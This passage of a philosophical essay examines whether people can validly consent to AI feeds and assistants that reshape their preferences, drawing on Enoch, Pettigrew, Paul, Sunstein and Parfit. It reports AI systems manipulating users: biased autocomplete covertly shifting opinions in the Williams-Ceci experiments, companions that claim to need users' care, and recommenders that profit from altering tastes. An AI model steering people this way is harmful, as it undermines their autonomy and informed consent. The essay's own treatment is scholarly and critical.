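Some writers see a more basic problem than badly written terms. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that consent normally depends on a stated purpose, a clear scope, identifiable responsible people, a limited period and a real way to withdraw, and that AI systems undermine all of these. They are writing about personal data and what generative models produce from it. Suppose a voice actor agrees to let a company use his recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could also produce his voice making a political endorsement or reciting hate speech. No form could list everything the model might say, so they conclude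 that he cannot give informed consent to what follows from his decision.

Their argument also applies to preferences. An assistant that talks to someone every day for years could influence her taste in food, her politics and what she expects from a marriage, and nobody can list all of these effects in advance.

One reply is that people often consent to outcomes they can't foresee. A student who enrols in a philosophy degree can't know which of her convictions will survive it. A patient in an early drug trial accepts the risk of undiscovered side effects, and bioethicists generally count her consent as informed. On Dougherty's account, a patient who can't follow an explanation of an operation's side effects can still learn that they are likely and minor, or rare and terrible. She then knows roughly how big a risk she is taking, which may be enough for her to take responsibility for it.

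I find this reply persuasive against the claim that nobody can consent to open-ended effects. But the patient and the student also have protections that the feed user lacks. The trial has a protocol, and the patient may leave at any point. The degree has a syllabus and an end date, and the university does not earn more when the student's convictions move in a particular direction. These protections let people agree to an unknown outcome while knowing what kind of process they are entering.

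The voice actor example also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Pistilli and Trevelin draw from it. He agreed to audiobooks, so anyone who uses the model to produce hate speech has exceeded his consent, and he can complain for that reason even if his consent to the audiobooks was valid. Similarly, an assistant's broad technical powers don't automatically make a user's consent uninformed, but they do make that consent easy to exceed.

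Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people freely authorise systems that later narrow their options. Mortgages also narrow people's later options, and we don't usually conclude that the borrower never consented. A system that changes what a person wants may be different, because it can influence whether she later chooses to keep using it.

Their worry about withdrawal is more serious. European data protection law requires that people can withdraw consent to the use of their data as easily as they gave it. Once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, removing its influence is very hard, so the right may have little effect. Similarly, the feed user can delete the app in December and still prefer clips. But withdrawing consent does not generally mean undoing what has already happened. A patient can stop a course of injections halfway, and the ones she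 has had stay in her body. If valid consent requires the power to withdraw, that means the power to stop the process. The runner can stop at any time by telling the assistant to drop the subject. The feed user can close her account, even if she loses something by doing so. The coffee drinker is free to leave, but has no reason to while she doesn't know what is going on.

### When a warning does not help

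Teng and colleagues cite a study of AI writing assistants that casts doubt on whether companies could fix most of these problems by telling people more. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published the study in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes what they did.

The researchers ran two online experiments with 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others got autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had programmed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the same arguments before writing. People who got the suggestions ended up almost half a point more in favour of testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted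 none of the suggested words shifted in that direction. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the new arguments alone don't seem to explain the result.

The other experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants that the assistant was biased before the writing task and others immediately after it. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. Most of the people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in *Sneaky*, published by Science News Explores.

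*Reactive Writers* (2026), a small interview study, may explain why the warnings failed. It showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions with an AI assistant and asked what they had been thinking. The writers had largely stopped searching their memories for ideas and were evaluating and building on what the assistant offered. A writer who knows that a suggestion is slanted can reject it and still spend the next minute thinking about the topic it raised. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not test warnings, and Williams-Ceci says that her own experiments could not identify the mechanism either.

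The study measured opinions shortly after a single session, so it doesn't show what happens to tastes over a year. A warning beside each suggestion might work better than one general notice, as Williams-Ceci suggests. Some of the warned participants may also have considered the arguments and found them good. Still, the result casts doubt on the view that a brief disclosure is enough to let users protect themselves.

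Users who can't resist an influence they've been warned about may still be able to give valid consent to it, because people often consent to influences they know they can't resist. A patient who accepts a general anaesthetic knows that she won't be able to stay awake by concentrating, and nobody thinks this makes her consent invalid. Similarly, people buy tickets for sad films knowing that they may not be able to help feeling sad. Consent is given before the influence starts, so that is when the person must be able to refuse.

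The researchers told participants about the bias and then had them write with the assistant anyway, so the experiment did not test whether people would decline to use it once warned. Some participants might have declined if they had been free to write without it.

But the anaesthetic patient also knows that she will be unable to resist. Someone who accepts a biased writing assistant after a warning may think she can protect herself by being careful. On this evidence, care will not help much, so someone who thinks this has underestimated the risk. A company that wants valid consent to such an influence therefore has to disclose the bias and also warn that knowing about it may not protect users.

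Resistance matters in a different way when the influence affects the decision to consent. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that robots with friendly faces and lifelike movements set off social reactions that people may be unable to suppress, however well they understand the machine. In one of their examples, people readily gave personal information to Boxie, a small MIT robot, because it was "adorable and unthreatening". If Boxie had asked permission to record their answers, its charm might have influenced that decision too. Berzuk and colleagues conclude that informed users may still be unable to make a meaningful choice. That seems right when the robot itself makes the request, but less so when someone decides at home to buy the robot after reading about it. They also say that physical robots provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen,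 so their argument is weaker for an assistant on a phone.

Valid consent therefore requires that a person can resist while she is deciding whether to begin, and that she can still stop later. She need not be able to take part in the process without being changed by it. Otherwise the runner could not consent either, since her whole aim was for the river runs to change her.

### Changes we cannot imagine beforehand

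The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different doubt about information. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach us something we could not have learned any other way and also change what we care about. Her best-known example is having a child.

Paul's argument starts from an ordinary picture of rational choice, in which we compare how good each outcome would be for us and how likely it is. Suppose a woman without children is thinking of having one. The value of the outcome depends a great deal on what it is like to be a parent to that child, and Paul argues that she cannot know this until she is one. A doctor may tell her the odds of a healthy pregnancy, but nobody can tell her how much she would value the result. If her present life is worth 30 to her on some scale, having a child is the better choice if life with the child would be worth 100, and the worse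 choice if it would be worth 10. She cannot work out which figure is right. The experience may also change the standard by which she judges it, so that she values it differently afterwards than she would have before.

Paul argues that other parents can tell her how things turned out for them, but that if she simply follows the averages, she is no longer choosing by her own view of her future. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally if she asks whether she wants to *discover* what life as a parent is like and who she will become.

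If this is correct, it is a problem for prediction, but it may not be one for consent. Fertility treatment is a good test. Suppose a woman asks a clinic to transfer an embryo, knowing the medical risks and knowing that she can't imagine what motherhood will be like. If her ignorance invalidated her consent, every doctor who treated a first-time mother would be treating her without permission, however carefully he had explained things. That is very hard to believe. Even parents who regret having children do not normally say that the clinic wronged them by relying on their signed consent.

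The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several explanations of why such consent is still valid. Some philosophers say it is enough that the doctor explained what could be explained and treated the patient fairly. Others say it is enough that the patient knows how poor her understanding is and prefers to go ahead anyway. The second explanation seems better for software, because it requires users to know that they are making a life-changing decision they poorly understand. Under the first, a company might do its part by publishing a decent explanation, even if its users had no idea they were facing such a decision.

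Prospective parents nearly always know that having a child will change what they want, because their friends often tell them so. Parenthood is a much bigger change than using an AI-driven feed, but it is a poor precedent because feed users think they are only choosing an app.

Of the three changes, the runner's probably comes closest to Paul's description, since she doesn't know what it is like to love running. But she may know what it is like to love swimming, and she can try a few runs and stop. A user who asked her assistant to help her become devoutly religious would be much more like the prospective parent. On the view I have just defended, she could consent to that too, provided she understood that she could not foresee the outcome.

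### Which of the three users consented

The runner's consent is valid even by a demanding standard, which requires the user to know that her tastes will change, in which direction, roughly by what means, and for whose benefit. She asked for a specific change and could stop at any time, and the only thing she couldn't know in advance was how it would feel to succeed.

The coffee drinker did not validly consent to what the company did. Her click was voluntary and she was competent, so it would count as consent under a standard that required only those two things. It fails the reasonable person standard because the terms left out the sponsor, and it also fails on scope. She might have agreed if the company had asked, but a colleague who would gladly have lent you her car can still object if you take it without asking. The company could have obtained valid consent by explaining at the start,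 in a sentence or two, that sponsors pay for some suggestions and that users often come to prefer the brands they see, even when they know about the payment.

The feed user is the hardest of the three to judge. She validly agreed to have posts ranked by how likely she was to open them. Her tastes changed as a side effect of that ranking, just as sterility is a side effect of the prostate operation, and by the reasonable person standard the company should have warned her that this might happen. On Dougherty's view, the company's failure to warn her invalidates her consent only if she would have refused after a warning. If she would have kept using the app after a plain warning in January, her consent is valid and the company was merely negligent, but if she would have closed the app, the company never had her permission. Nobody asked her in January, and by December she already prefers short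 videos, which could affect her answer.

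## Consent based on preferences the system has shaped

Suppose that in September the feed company tries to put right what it failed to do in January. It writes to every user, explains on one clear page that its ranking tends to move people from articles to short videos, and asks whether they want to carry on. The feed user's year then looks like this:

| Date | What happens | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|
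| January | She accepts the app's terms without any warning about her tastes. | Long articles |
| February to August | The feed shows her more clips and she opens more of them. | Articles at first, later either |
| September | She reads the company's page and agrees to carry on. | Short videos |
| December | A survey asks whether she is happy with her feed. She is. | Short videos |

By the ordinary standards for valid consent, her answer in September is much better than her click in January. She is competent, nobody is pressuring her, and she now knows what the ranking does to people's tastes. But she says yes because she enjoys the clips, and eight months on the company's own feed largely created that preference. If she had read the same page in January, she might have closed the app.

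Consent can be valid even when it rests on a preference that the other party created. A piano teacher has often created the love of playing that leads a pupil to sign up for a third year of lessons, and nobody thinks the pupil's agreement is void. If the feed user's agreement is worth less than the pupil's, the reason must lie in how the feed shaped her preference.

### Enoch on preferences shaped by injustice

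Philosophers have studied this problem in people who accept their own oppression. In some strongly patriarchal communities, women go hungry so that their husbands and sons can have more than enough to eat. A woman who grew up there may sincerely prefer this arrangement. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one formed in response to limited options or social pressure.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), the philosopher David Enoch asks when consent based on such a preference loses its usual force. He thinks consent matters because it is good for people to run their own lives, which can mean two things. Someone has sovereignty over a decision if she has the last word on it, and what Enoch calls nonalienation if the decision follows from her own deep commitments. The hungry woman has sovereignty, since nobody overrules her at the table, but Enoch doubts that the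 commitment she acts on is really hers.

One popular test says that a preference is a person's own if she endorses it, meaning that she wants to have it and act on it. Enoch rejects this test because the woman may endorse her preference wholeheartedly, which would only show how deep the oppression goes. He also denies that the preference's content is the problem. Another woman might eat less for her husband's sake purely out of love, in a place where nobody expects it, and her choice could be fully autonomous. So he looks at the preference's history, and holds that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way.

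The last phrase excludes some accidental connections. If a kidnapper locks a man for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man comes to love playing it, Enoch thinks this love can still be fully the man's own. The kidnapping caused it, but not because the kidnapping was unjust. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference.

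Some adaptive preferences pass the test. A teenager who wants above all to compose discovers that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy even to a career in music. If she then lets you take her instruments, you are not stealing them, because nobody wronged her. But if someone lied to her about her prospects as a musician, her consent may not have its full force. Enoch thinks this is so even if you were not the one who lied.

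Enoch does not discuss AI, but his account extends easily to the coffee drinker. Suppose she signs up for a monthly delivery of the sponsor's brand. She has her taste for it because the company hid the sponsorship from her, so her consent to the delivery is weaker than it looks, though only a little, since the wrong was small.

The feed user is harder to classify. The company owed her a warning in January and didn't give one, but the piano case suggests that this matters only if the omission helped shape her taste. Under Enoch's criterion, her consent in September, like her consent in January, therefore depends on whether a warning would have made her leave, which is unknown.

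The criterion also can't show that the drift itself wronged her. It would be circular to say that the feed wronged her by making her taste less autonomous, and that her taste is less autonomous because the feed wronged her. To avoid this, Enoch requires the injustice to consist in something else, which could be an earlier violation of her autonomy. A critic of the feed therefore has to find an independent wrong before using his account to question her later consent.

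### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, argues that a preference can come from injustice and still be autonomous. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his own problems. The man can't stop street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. In time he comes to value working with them, and he would now choose it even if he could end the oppression by himself. Oppression produced this preference by ruling out acting alone, which he used to prefer, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices based on it nonautonomous.

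Enoch can answer that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps after they have understood how they got it. The activist knows what drove him to the group. This answer works less well for another of Pettigrew's cases, in which a sexist society corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel but lets boys do as they please. The girls grow up with sounder values than the boys, and most of them may never have thought about why.

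Pettigrew's other objection concerns systems that satisfy the preferences they create. In a society where the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward self-interest, women might become somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more self-centred, and everyone might get what they want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter about either question.

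A feed that gives people a taste for clips and then supplies clips has a similar structure, although Pettigrew is writing about societies. But the circularity is a problem only when nothing else settles whether the system wrongs anyone. The coffee company hid a sponsor, which was wrong whatever its users now like to drink, and Enoch expects that we can usually rely on clear injustices like this. The objection is more troubling for a feed whose owner has been open from the start, because the only evidence about whether it treats people badly may then be their enjoyment of things it led them to like.

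### Room and resources for agency

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Pettigrew (2026) argues that only some of the mechanisms that form preferences produce ones that can support effective consent. A philosophy journal accepted the article in May 2026, and Pettigrew explains its main cases in a post with the same title on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He is writing about people under unjust social pressure, such as pressure from a bullying family, and not about AI. He leaves open what to say about pressure that is not social or not unjust.

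In one case, a visitor admires an ornament and his host tells him to keep it. She always wants other people to have what they would like, because her family punished her whenever she sought something for her own enjoyment. Really wanting what her family demanded was safer than pretending to, because she might have slipped if she were pretending. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than if the host had never offered it.

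In another example, Holt never wanted children but agrees to have one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Looking after the child changes Holt's mind. Imaginative play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, comes to seem part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective, even though Holt's preference, like the host's, resulted from unjust pressure.

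He attributes the difference to attention. Holt's preference changed through years of close contact with the thing itself, which left Holt free to decide what to make of it. The host's family gave her little freedom to decide what to want, because it punished her for wanting anything else. Pettigrew adds that people need resources for deciding as well as the freedom to decide. He describes a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery because every film, novel and school lesson of her youth taught her that only a working life has value. Nobody threatened her, but she had no access to another way of thinking.

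Extending this to software is not an obvious step, since a ranking program is neither a bullying family nor clearly an injustice. Still, we can ask how much room and what resources any influence leaves a person. The runner has plenty of both. She spends hours running and can compare it with the Saturday mornings she used to spend in bed. A user might have much less room if her AI companion claims to need her care, as some companions did in Chen and Hiniker's study. If she comes to want longer evenings with it because wanting them is easier than feeling guilty, she is in a position like the host's.

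The feed user has room, since nobody penalises her for reading, but she may lack resources. If the ranking has pushed long articles out of her feed, she is comparing recent clips with articles she last enjoyed months ago. A feed that kept a few good articles near the top would leave her better able to judge. She has also had months of contact with clips, but flicking past them involves very little of what Pettigrew means by attention. He borrows another example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a woman thinks carefully about a daughter-in-law she had found undignified and comes to see her as spontaneous.

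The account may still be too permissive about software that controls what people attend to. Nobody chose which moments of parenthood Holt would notice, but the runner's assistant asks after each run what she liked about it and never asks about her knees. That's acceptable because she wanted help enjoying running. If an assistant asked the same question about a product she had shown no interest in, she would still attend closely to the product and form her own opinion, but she would base it on aspects that someone else had selected.

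### Approval after the change

A company might prefer to skip these histories and ask whether its users are happy now. In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. They said a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says that the aim is people's welfare and that their own judgement is good but imperfect evidence of it. So the "as judged by themselves" standard was not designed to test for permission, and later approval can't replace consent. If your neighbour takes your bicycle without asking and you tell him that evening that you don't mind, you have forgiven him, but he still took it without permission. Similarly, the feed user's contentment in December can't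 authorise what the company did in the spring.

Approval might still show that the change was good for her. Approval works well as a test when the nudge helps people reach a goal they already have, as when a man with heart disease keeps forgetting his pills and is glad of his doctor's text messages, but it works badly when the nudge produces the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, an employee whom a default rule enrols in a cheap, basic health plan likes it and doesn't want to switch. She would have felt the same about an expensive plan with fuller cover if that had been the default. Sunstein admits that the test can't show which default is better, and he recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. He thinks the test can still rule out some nudges. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer who takes one dislikes it, the nudge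 fails the test.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar conclusion about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, where people might be happy whichever way they chose. An earlier draft of their paper raised the worry that a nudge can itself cause people to approve of it. The philosopher Pettigrew (2022) discusses that draft in *Nudging for changing selves*. He imagines that he prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he was nudged. The nudge passes the "as judged by themselves" test, but only because it changed the values by which he judges it, and it still seems illegitimate.

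The survey in December has the same weakness. The feed user is content with clips, but if the app had kept showing her articles, she would probably have been content with those, so her answer gives the company no reason to prefer one feed to the other. Good ratings are also weak evidence because, in Sharma and colleagues' study, even people who had acted on false beliefs rated their conversations favourably.

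Being glad about a choice can mislead us even when nobody has steered us. In a case that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, a woman called Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. If she goes ahead, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a poor reason for going ahead.

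One fix is to ask people before the change as well as after it. The runner passes this test because she asked for the change in winter and welcomes it in spring. The coffee drinker would probably have refused if she had known about the sponsor, and the feed user might have refused in January too.

Pettigrew thinks even approval both before and after a change is not always enough. Suppose a man rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he stays childless, his ratings will not change. If he adopts, he will become gloomier about everything and rate life as a parent at 12 and life without children at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting takes him to a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he valued at 120. Pettigrew's remedy is to keep both questions but have the person answer each using a weighted combination of their values over their whole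 life. He concedes that a government would find it hard to learn those weights. A feed company would find it no easier, because it mostly knows what people click on.

Many users will have had no view in January about which tastes they wanted to end up with. When people have not yet set their goals, Pettigrew would let a government steer them only towards goals they would have set for themselves. Nobody sets her goals entirely on her own, so he bases his objection to any further steering on power. He does not want governments, or perhaps anyone with very great power over people's lives, to decide what people will care about.

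### Earlier selves and the right to leave

Asking people before a change gives the earlier self a say in what happens to the later one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man she is then married to as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

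Parfit suggests that the nobleman's wife may see herself as bound to the young man he was, and may think the older man has no power to release her. If that is right, an earlier self can sometimes overrule a later one. Suppose the feed user had told an assistant in January, "If I ever ask for nothing but clips, say no", and in December she asks for nothing but clips. It would be absurd to treat her as a different person, because few people see what they watch as essential to who they are, the way the nobleman saw his ideals. Refusing her would also take away what Enoch calls sovereignty, the final say over her own affairs.

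But if any later wish cancels an earlier one, a company that can cause the later wish can release itself from any promise it makes. It seems better to let her cancel her instruction whenever she likes, but not to let the company rely fully on the cancellation if its product changed her mind and she doesn't know it. Similarly, Enoch suggests that to make a suspect preference their own, a person may have to understand what was wrong with its origin and endorse it anyway, from motives that don't have the same flaw.

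The runner did the opposite of the nobleman, because in winter she agreed to a change in who she would be by spring. That seems unobjectionable as long as her winter consent only allows the assistant to begin. It would be different if she had told the assistant to keep her running even if she begged it to stop, because she would be the one with sore knees in spring.

The later self needs to be able to stop, but this protects her only if she still wants to. Suppose clips make up 20 per cent of the feed in January and their share rises by 5 percentage points a month. The user gets used to each month's mixture, and would leave only if the share jumped more than 10 points above what she is used to. In January she would have left a feed with 35 per cent clips. By December clips make up 75 per cent, and she has never wanted to leave.

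She was free to leave throughout that year, and that freedom would have protected her if the app had filled up with advertisements or started charging a fee. It can't protect her from a change that gradually removes her wish to leave. Her staying is therefore weak evidence that she agrees to the change. A company that wanted better evidence could ask her early, perhaps after the first month, while she still remembers why she started using the app.

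### Following what users want to want

Another proposal is that systems should take account of meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* gives the example of one of its two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change. That author might be happy to acquire the taste by cooking but resent acquiring it from a supermarket's hidden advertising.

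The paper argues that other technical remedies leave this out. One has a recommender select items by the preferences a user would have had if she had never used it. This removes the reward for changing her preferences, but an assistant built that way would keep treating the runner as someone who hates running. Only her meta-preferences show that she welcomes the change.

In practice, a system would ask before showing someone an item that was likely to change her, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. It could also tell her what it had inferred about her, such as a love of 1970s musicals, so that she could say whether that was right or just the result of one unusual weekend of viewing. The feed user might have received a message in March saying that she seemed to be moving from articles to clips and asking whether she wanted to. All this assumes that a system can predict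 how its suggestions will change a particular person, but the experiments on X and on warm chatbots mainly measured average effects across groups.

A deeper difficulty is that a system could also shape meta-preferences. The paper concedes this and says nobody knows how easy it would be. It claims that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, since a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a feed can influence someone for years, not just the few minutes a restaurant has.

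Appealing to higher-order preferences does not help, because they can adapt too. Pettigrew describes a gay man from a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on. Something milder could happen to the feed user. In January she wants to be a person who reads, and by December she may think that wish was snobbish. The feed may also have influenced whether she approves of this new opinion.

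The regress applies to whatever she wants now, at any level, but not to what she wrote down before the feed had any effect on her. Suppose the app asked new users what they hoped to get from it, and she wrote, "I want to keep reading long pieces." Her written answer would stay the same, though the feed may change how she feels about it. The company could compare that answer with what she opens and show it to her when the two differ greatly.

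The record of what she wanted in January only has to be independent of the system it is meant to check, so it doesn't matter that ten years on other apps had already shaped her wishes. Similarly, an auditor needs to be independent of the firm whose accounts she examines, but it doesn't matter who trained her. A more serious problem is that people rightly outgrow their earlier wishes. If a boy of sixteen writes "never let me turn into someone who likes opera", his music app should not still be following that instruction when he is fifty. So the record should be used as a reason to ask her what she wants now, and she should decide.

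She will still read her old note with her new tastes, and she may dismiss it. A fortnight away from the app might help her judge, though the results from X suggest that some of the app's influence would persist through the accounts she follows. Pettigrew's surgery patient had no access to another way of thinking about her life, but the note at least gives the feed user one, in her own words. If she reads it, understands how the feed changed her taste and still keeps the clips, the company has a better reason to rely on her answer than it had in September, when she knew what the feed does to people in general but had no reminder of what she had wanted for herself.

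## Harm when the preferences that measure it change

The consent argument also requires that the change harms nobody. The feed company might say that it found no user in its data who is worse off than she would have been without the feed. The feed user would agree in December that she is doing fine, though people often approve of whatever tastes they end up with.

### Finding no harm and doing none

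A company can look for harm it has caused and find none, because some harms take years to appear. A woman who reads a little less each month may notice nothing until she has to read a long report on her mother's illness and can't concentrate on it. A seven-week experiment like the one on X would probably be too short to detect this.

Other harms are too small or too rare to show in an average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed shortens the sleep of each of its ten million users by two minutes a night. Together they lose more than 300,000 hours every night. But if people's sleep typically varies by about an hour, a gap of two or three minutes could easily appear by chance in a study that compares 1,000 users with 1,000 non-users. The harm would be even harder to detect if one user in 200 lost an hour and the rest lost nothing, because the average would fall by only 18 seconds. Two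 minutes might not count under a law against significant harm, but the claim in the consent argument is that the change harms *no one*.

Judging whether a feed harmed a user also means comparing her life with the one she would have had without it, which nobody can observe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has the same problem because it defines influence as a difference between how someone's preferences develop and how they would have developed had the system done nothing. According to the paper, "doing nothing" is hard to pin down in practice. For a feed, it could mean a chronological list of posts or no app at all. Everyone in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues was using X, so the experiment could not measure the effects of using X itself.

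Even people who stay off an app may be a poor comparison group, because their friends use it and talk about what they see there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the study of changing preferences from one user to a population, where the outcome also depends on how people are connected and how much they differ.

Finally, platforms record only part of what happens to their users. Developers usually judge a recommender by clicks and similar behaviour, and *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that clicks cannot show how good users think the recommendations are or how confident they feel about their decisions. The company could ask users, but their answers may depend on how it asks. According to *Constructive Alignment*, people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between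 options, rate the options or put a price on them. So the company might reach different conclusions about the feed user's preferences if it asked her to rate her evenings than if it asked what she would pay to keep the app.

Better research could solve much of this. But even if the company knew exactly how the feed user's life would have gone without the feed, it would still have to decide which life was better for her, and her own answer would have been different in January than in December.

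### Two lives and two standards

On one common view of welfare, a person's life goes better the more it satisfies her preferences. That seems to respect her judgement, but it doesn't tell us which preferences to use when they change. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Score by her old preferences | Score by her new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A life of reading | 10 | 3 |
| A life of watching videos | 2 | 12 |

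The change seriously harms her when measured by her old preferences (from 10 to 2) but greatly benefits her when measured by her new ones (from 3 to 12).

We could instead judge each life by the preferences she would have while living it, which seems fair because she is the one living it. Reading then scores 10 and videos score 12, so the change helps her slightly. But the feed raised the score of the video life from 2 to 12 by changing her preferences, without improving any of the videos. If we measure harm this way, a company can make its product look good for people by giving them tastes that are easy to satisfy.

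A compromise is to count both sets of preferences. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the old ones and 1 − *w* the weight on the new ones. The video life then scores 2*w* + 12(1 − *w*), or 12 − 10*w*. If she stays a reader, she never acquires the new preferences, so the reading life scores 10 whatever *w* is. The change is therefore better for her only if 12 − 10*w* is more than 10, which requires *w* to be below 0.2. If the two sets count equally, the video life scores 7, which is less than 10, so the feed has harmed her.

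Weighting each set of preferences by the number of years she holds it leads to a result that is hard to believe. The same feed would benefit her if she switched to videos at 30 but harm her if she switched at 35. Suppose her adult life runs from 20 to 80. If she switches at 30, she has held her old preferences for 10 of the 60 years, and the change scores about 10.3. If she switches at 35, it scores 9.5.

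### Pettigrew's weighted average

This way of scoring a change comes from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). To work out how a person should choose when her values may change, Pettigrew treats her as a series of selves who have to decide together. He scores each possible course of her life by averaging the values that her selves on that course would give it.

In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values the conservation job at 5 and the police job at 3, because the police would give her little freedom to direct her own work. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity and will then rate the police job at 10 and conservation at 1. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores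 5. So she should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

This calculation doesn't use the 1, because only Aneri's police officer self would rate conservation so low, and that self never exists if she goes into conservation. For the same reason, the compromise doesn't use the 3 in the table for the feed user. If it did, the reading life would score 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*), and the change would be better for her whenever *w* was below about 0.53 instead of 0.2. Pettigrew's way of assigning the values seems right here, because a woman who keeps reading never becomes someone who finds reading boring.

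His rule still counts satisfying new preferences as a gain, however they arose. With equal weights, a feed would only have to raise her score for the video life above 18 to outweigh her old preferences against it.

The answer depends heavily on how much weight each self gets, which is the subject of the second half of the book. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks whether the self who is deciding should count for more than the others, and whether past selves should count at all. Someone planning her own career can settle these questions for herself, but a feed company that settles them for its users is deciding whether its own product counts as having harmed them.

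Pettigrew also concedes that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, when staying childless is always worth 1 to him. As she grows up, he will get evidence about whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, and will come to prefer whichever he thinks more likely. If we describe the outcome as "adopting Sophie", he values it at 2 at every stage, so he should adopt her. If we separate the introverted Sophie from the extroverted one and weight his selves at different times equally, adopting has an average value of 0, so he should stay childless. The finer description counts the times when he wants one kind of daughter and has the other.

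His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. A company that runs a feed could hardly do this, because it doesn't know in January what its users will care about in December.

### Do the scores share a scale?

All these calculations assume that a point on the new scale is worth as much as a point on the old one. This may be false because of how decision theorists measure the strength of a preference. They give a person's worst outcome one number and her best outcome a higher one, say 0 and 100. If she is indifferent between an evening of clips and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the clips score 70.

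The two end points are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. So doubling all the feed user's new scores would describe her new preferences just as accurately. But the video life would then score 24 by those preferences, and the change would be better for her whenever *w* was below about 0.64.

One proposal is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. If the only outcomes are the two lives in the table, the change scores 1 − *w* and staying a reader scores 1, so the change can never be better for her. Pettigrew rejects this proposal because it lets a person's imagination change the scores. A man who kept imagining worse tortures would lower the bottom of his scale, which would raise the score of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream, even though the ice cream would be no better for him than before.

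Pettigrew's own solution is to have people compare differences. The feed user might say that the value she places on a night of clips has risen since January, and that the rise is as large as the difference she then saw between a week in Rome and a weekend at home. Two suitable judgements of this kind are enough to put both sets of preferences on one scale. This is easier than putting a number on each feeling, but she still has to remember accurately how much she cared about things in January, and by December her memories of reading may have changed along with her tastes.

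There may also be no correct number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that representing what people value as a single quantity ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. The feed user may think that a good essay and a funny clip are good in such different ways that neither is worth a definite amount of the other. The threshold of 0.2 would then come only from the arithmetic and wouldn't measure anything about her.

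### A formal model of changing preferences

Computer scientists face the same choice of standard when they set a program's goal. Micah Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system learns a policy, or way of acting, that earns the highest total reward on average. The user's preferences are built into the reward function, which stays fixed.

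Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of functions, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. Each value of θ stands for a state of mind the user could be in, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, so a clip she watches today can alter the function that scores tomorrow's clip. If one policy is best by every reward function she could come to have, the system should follow it. They call the situation "normatively ambiguous" when no such policy exists.

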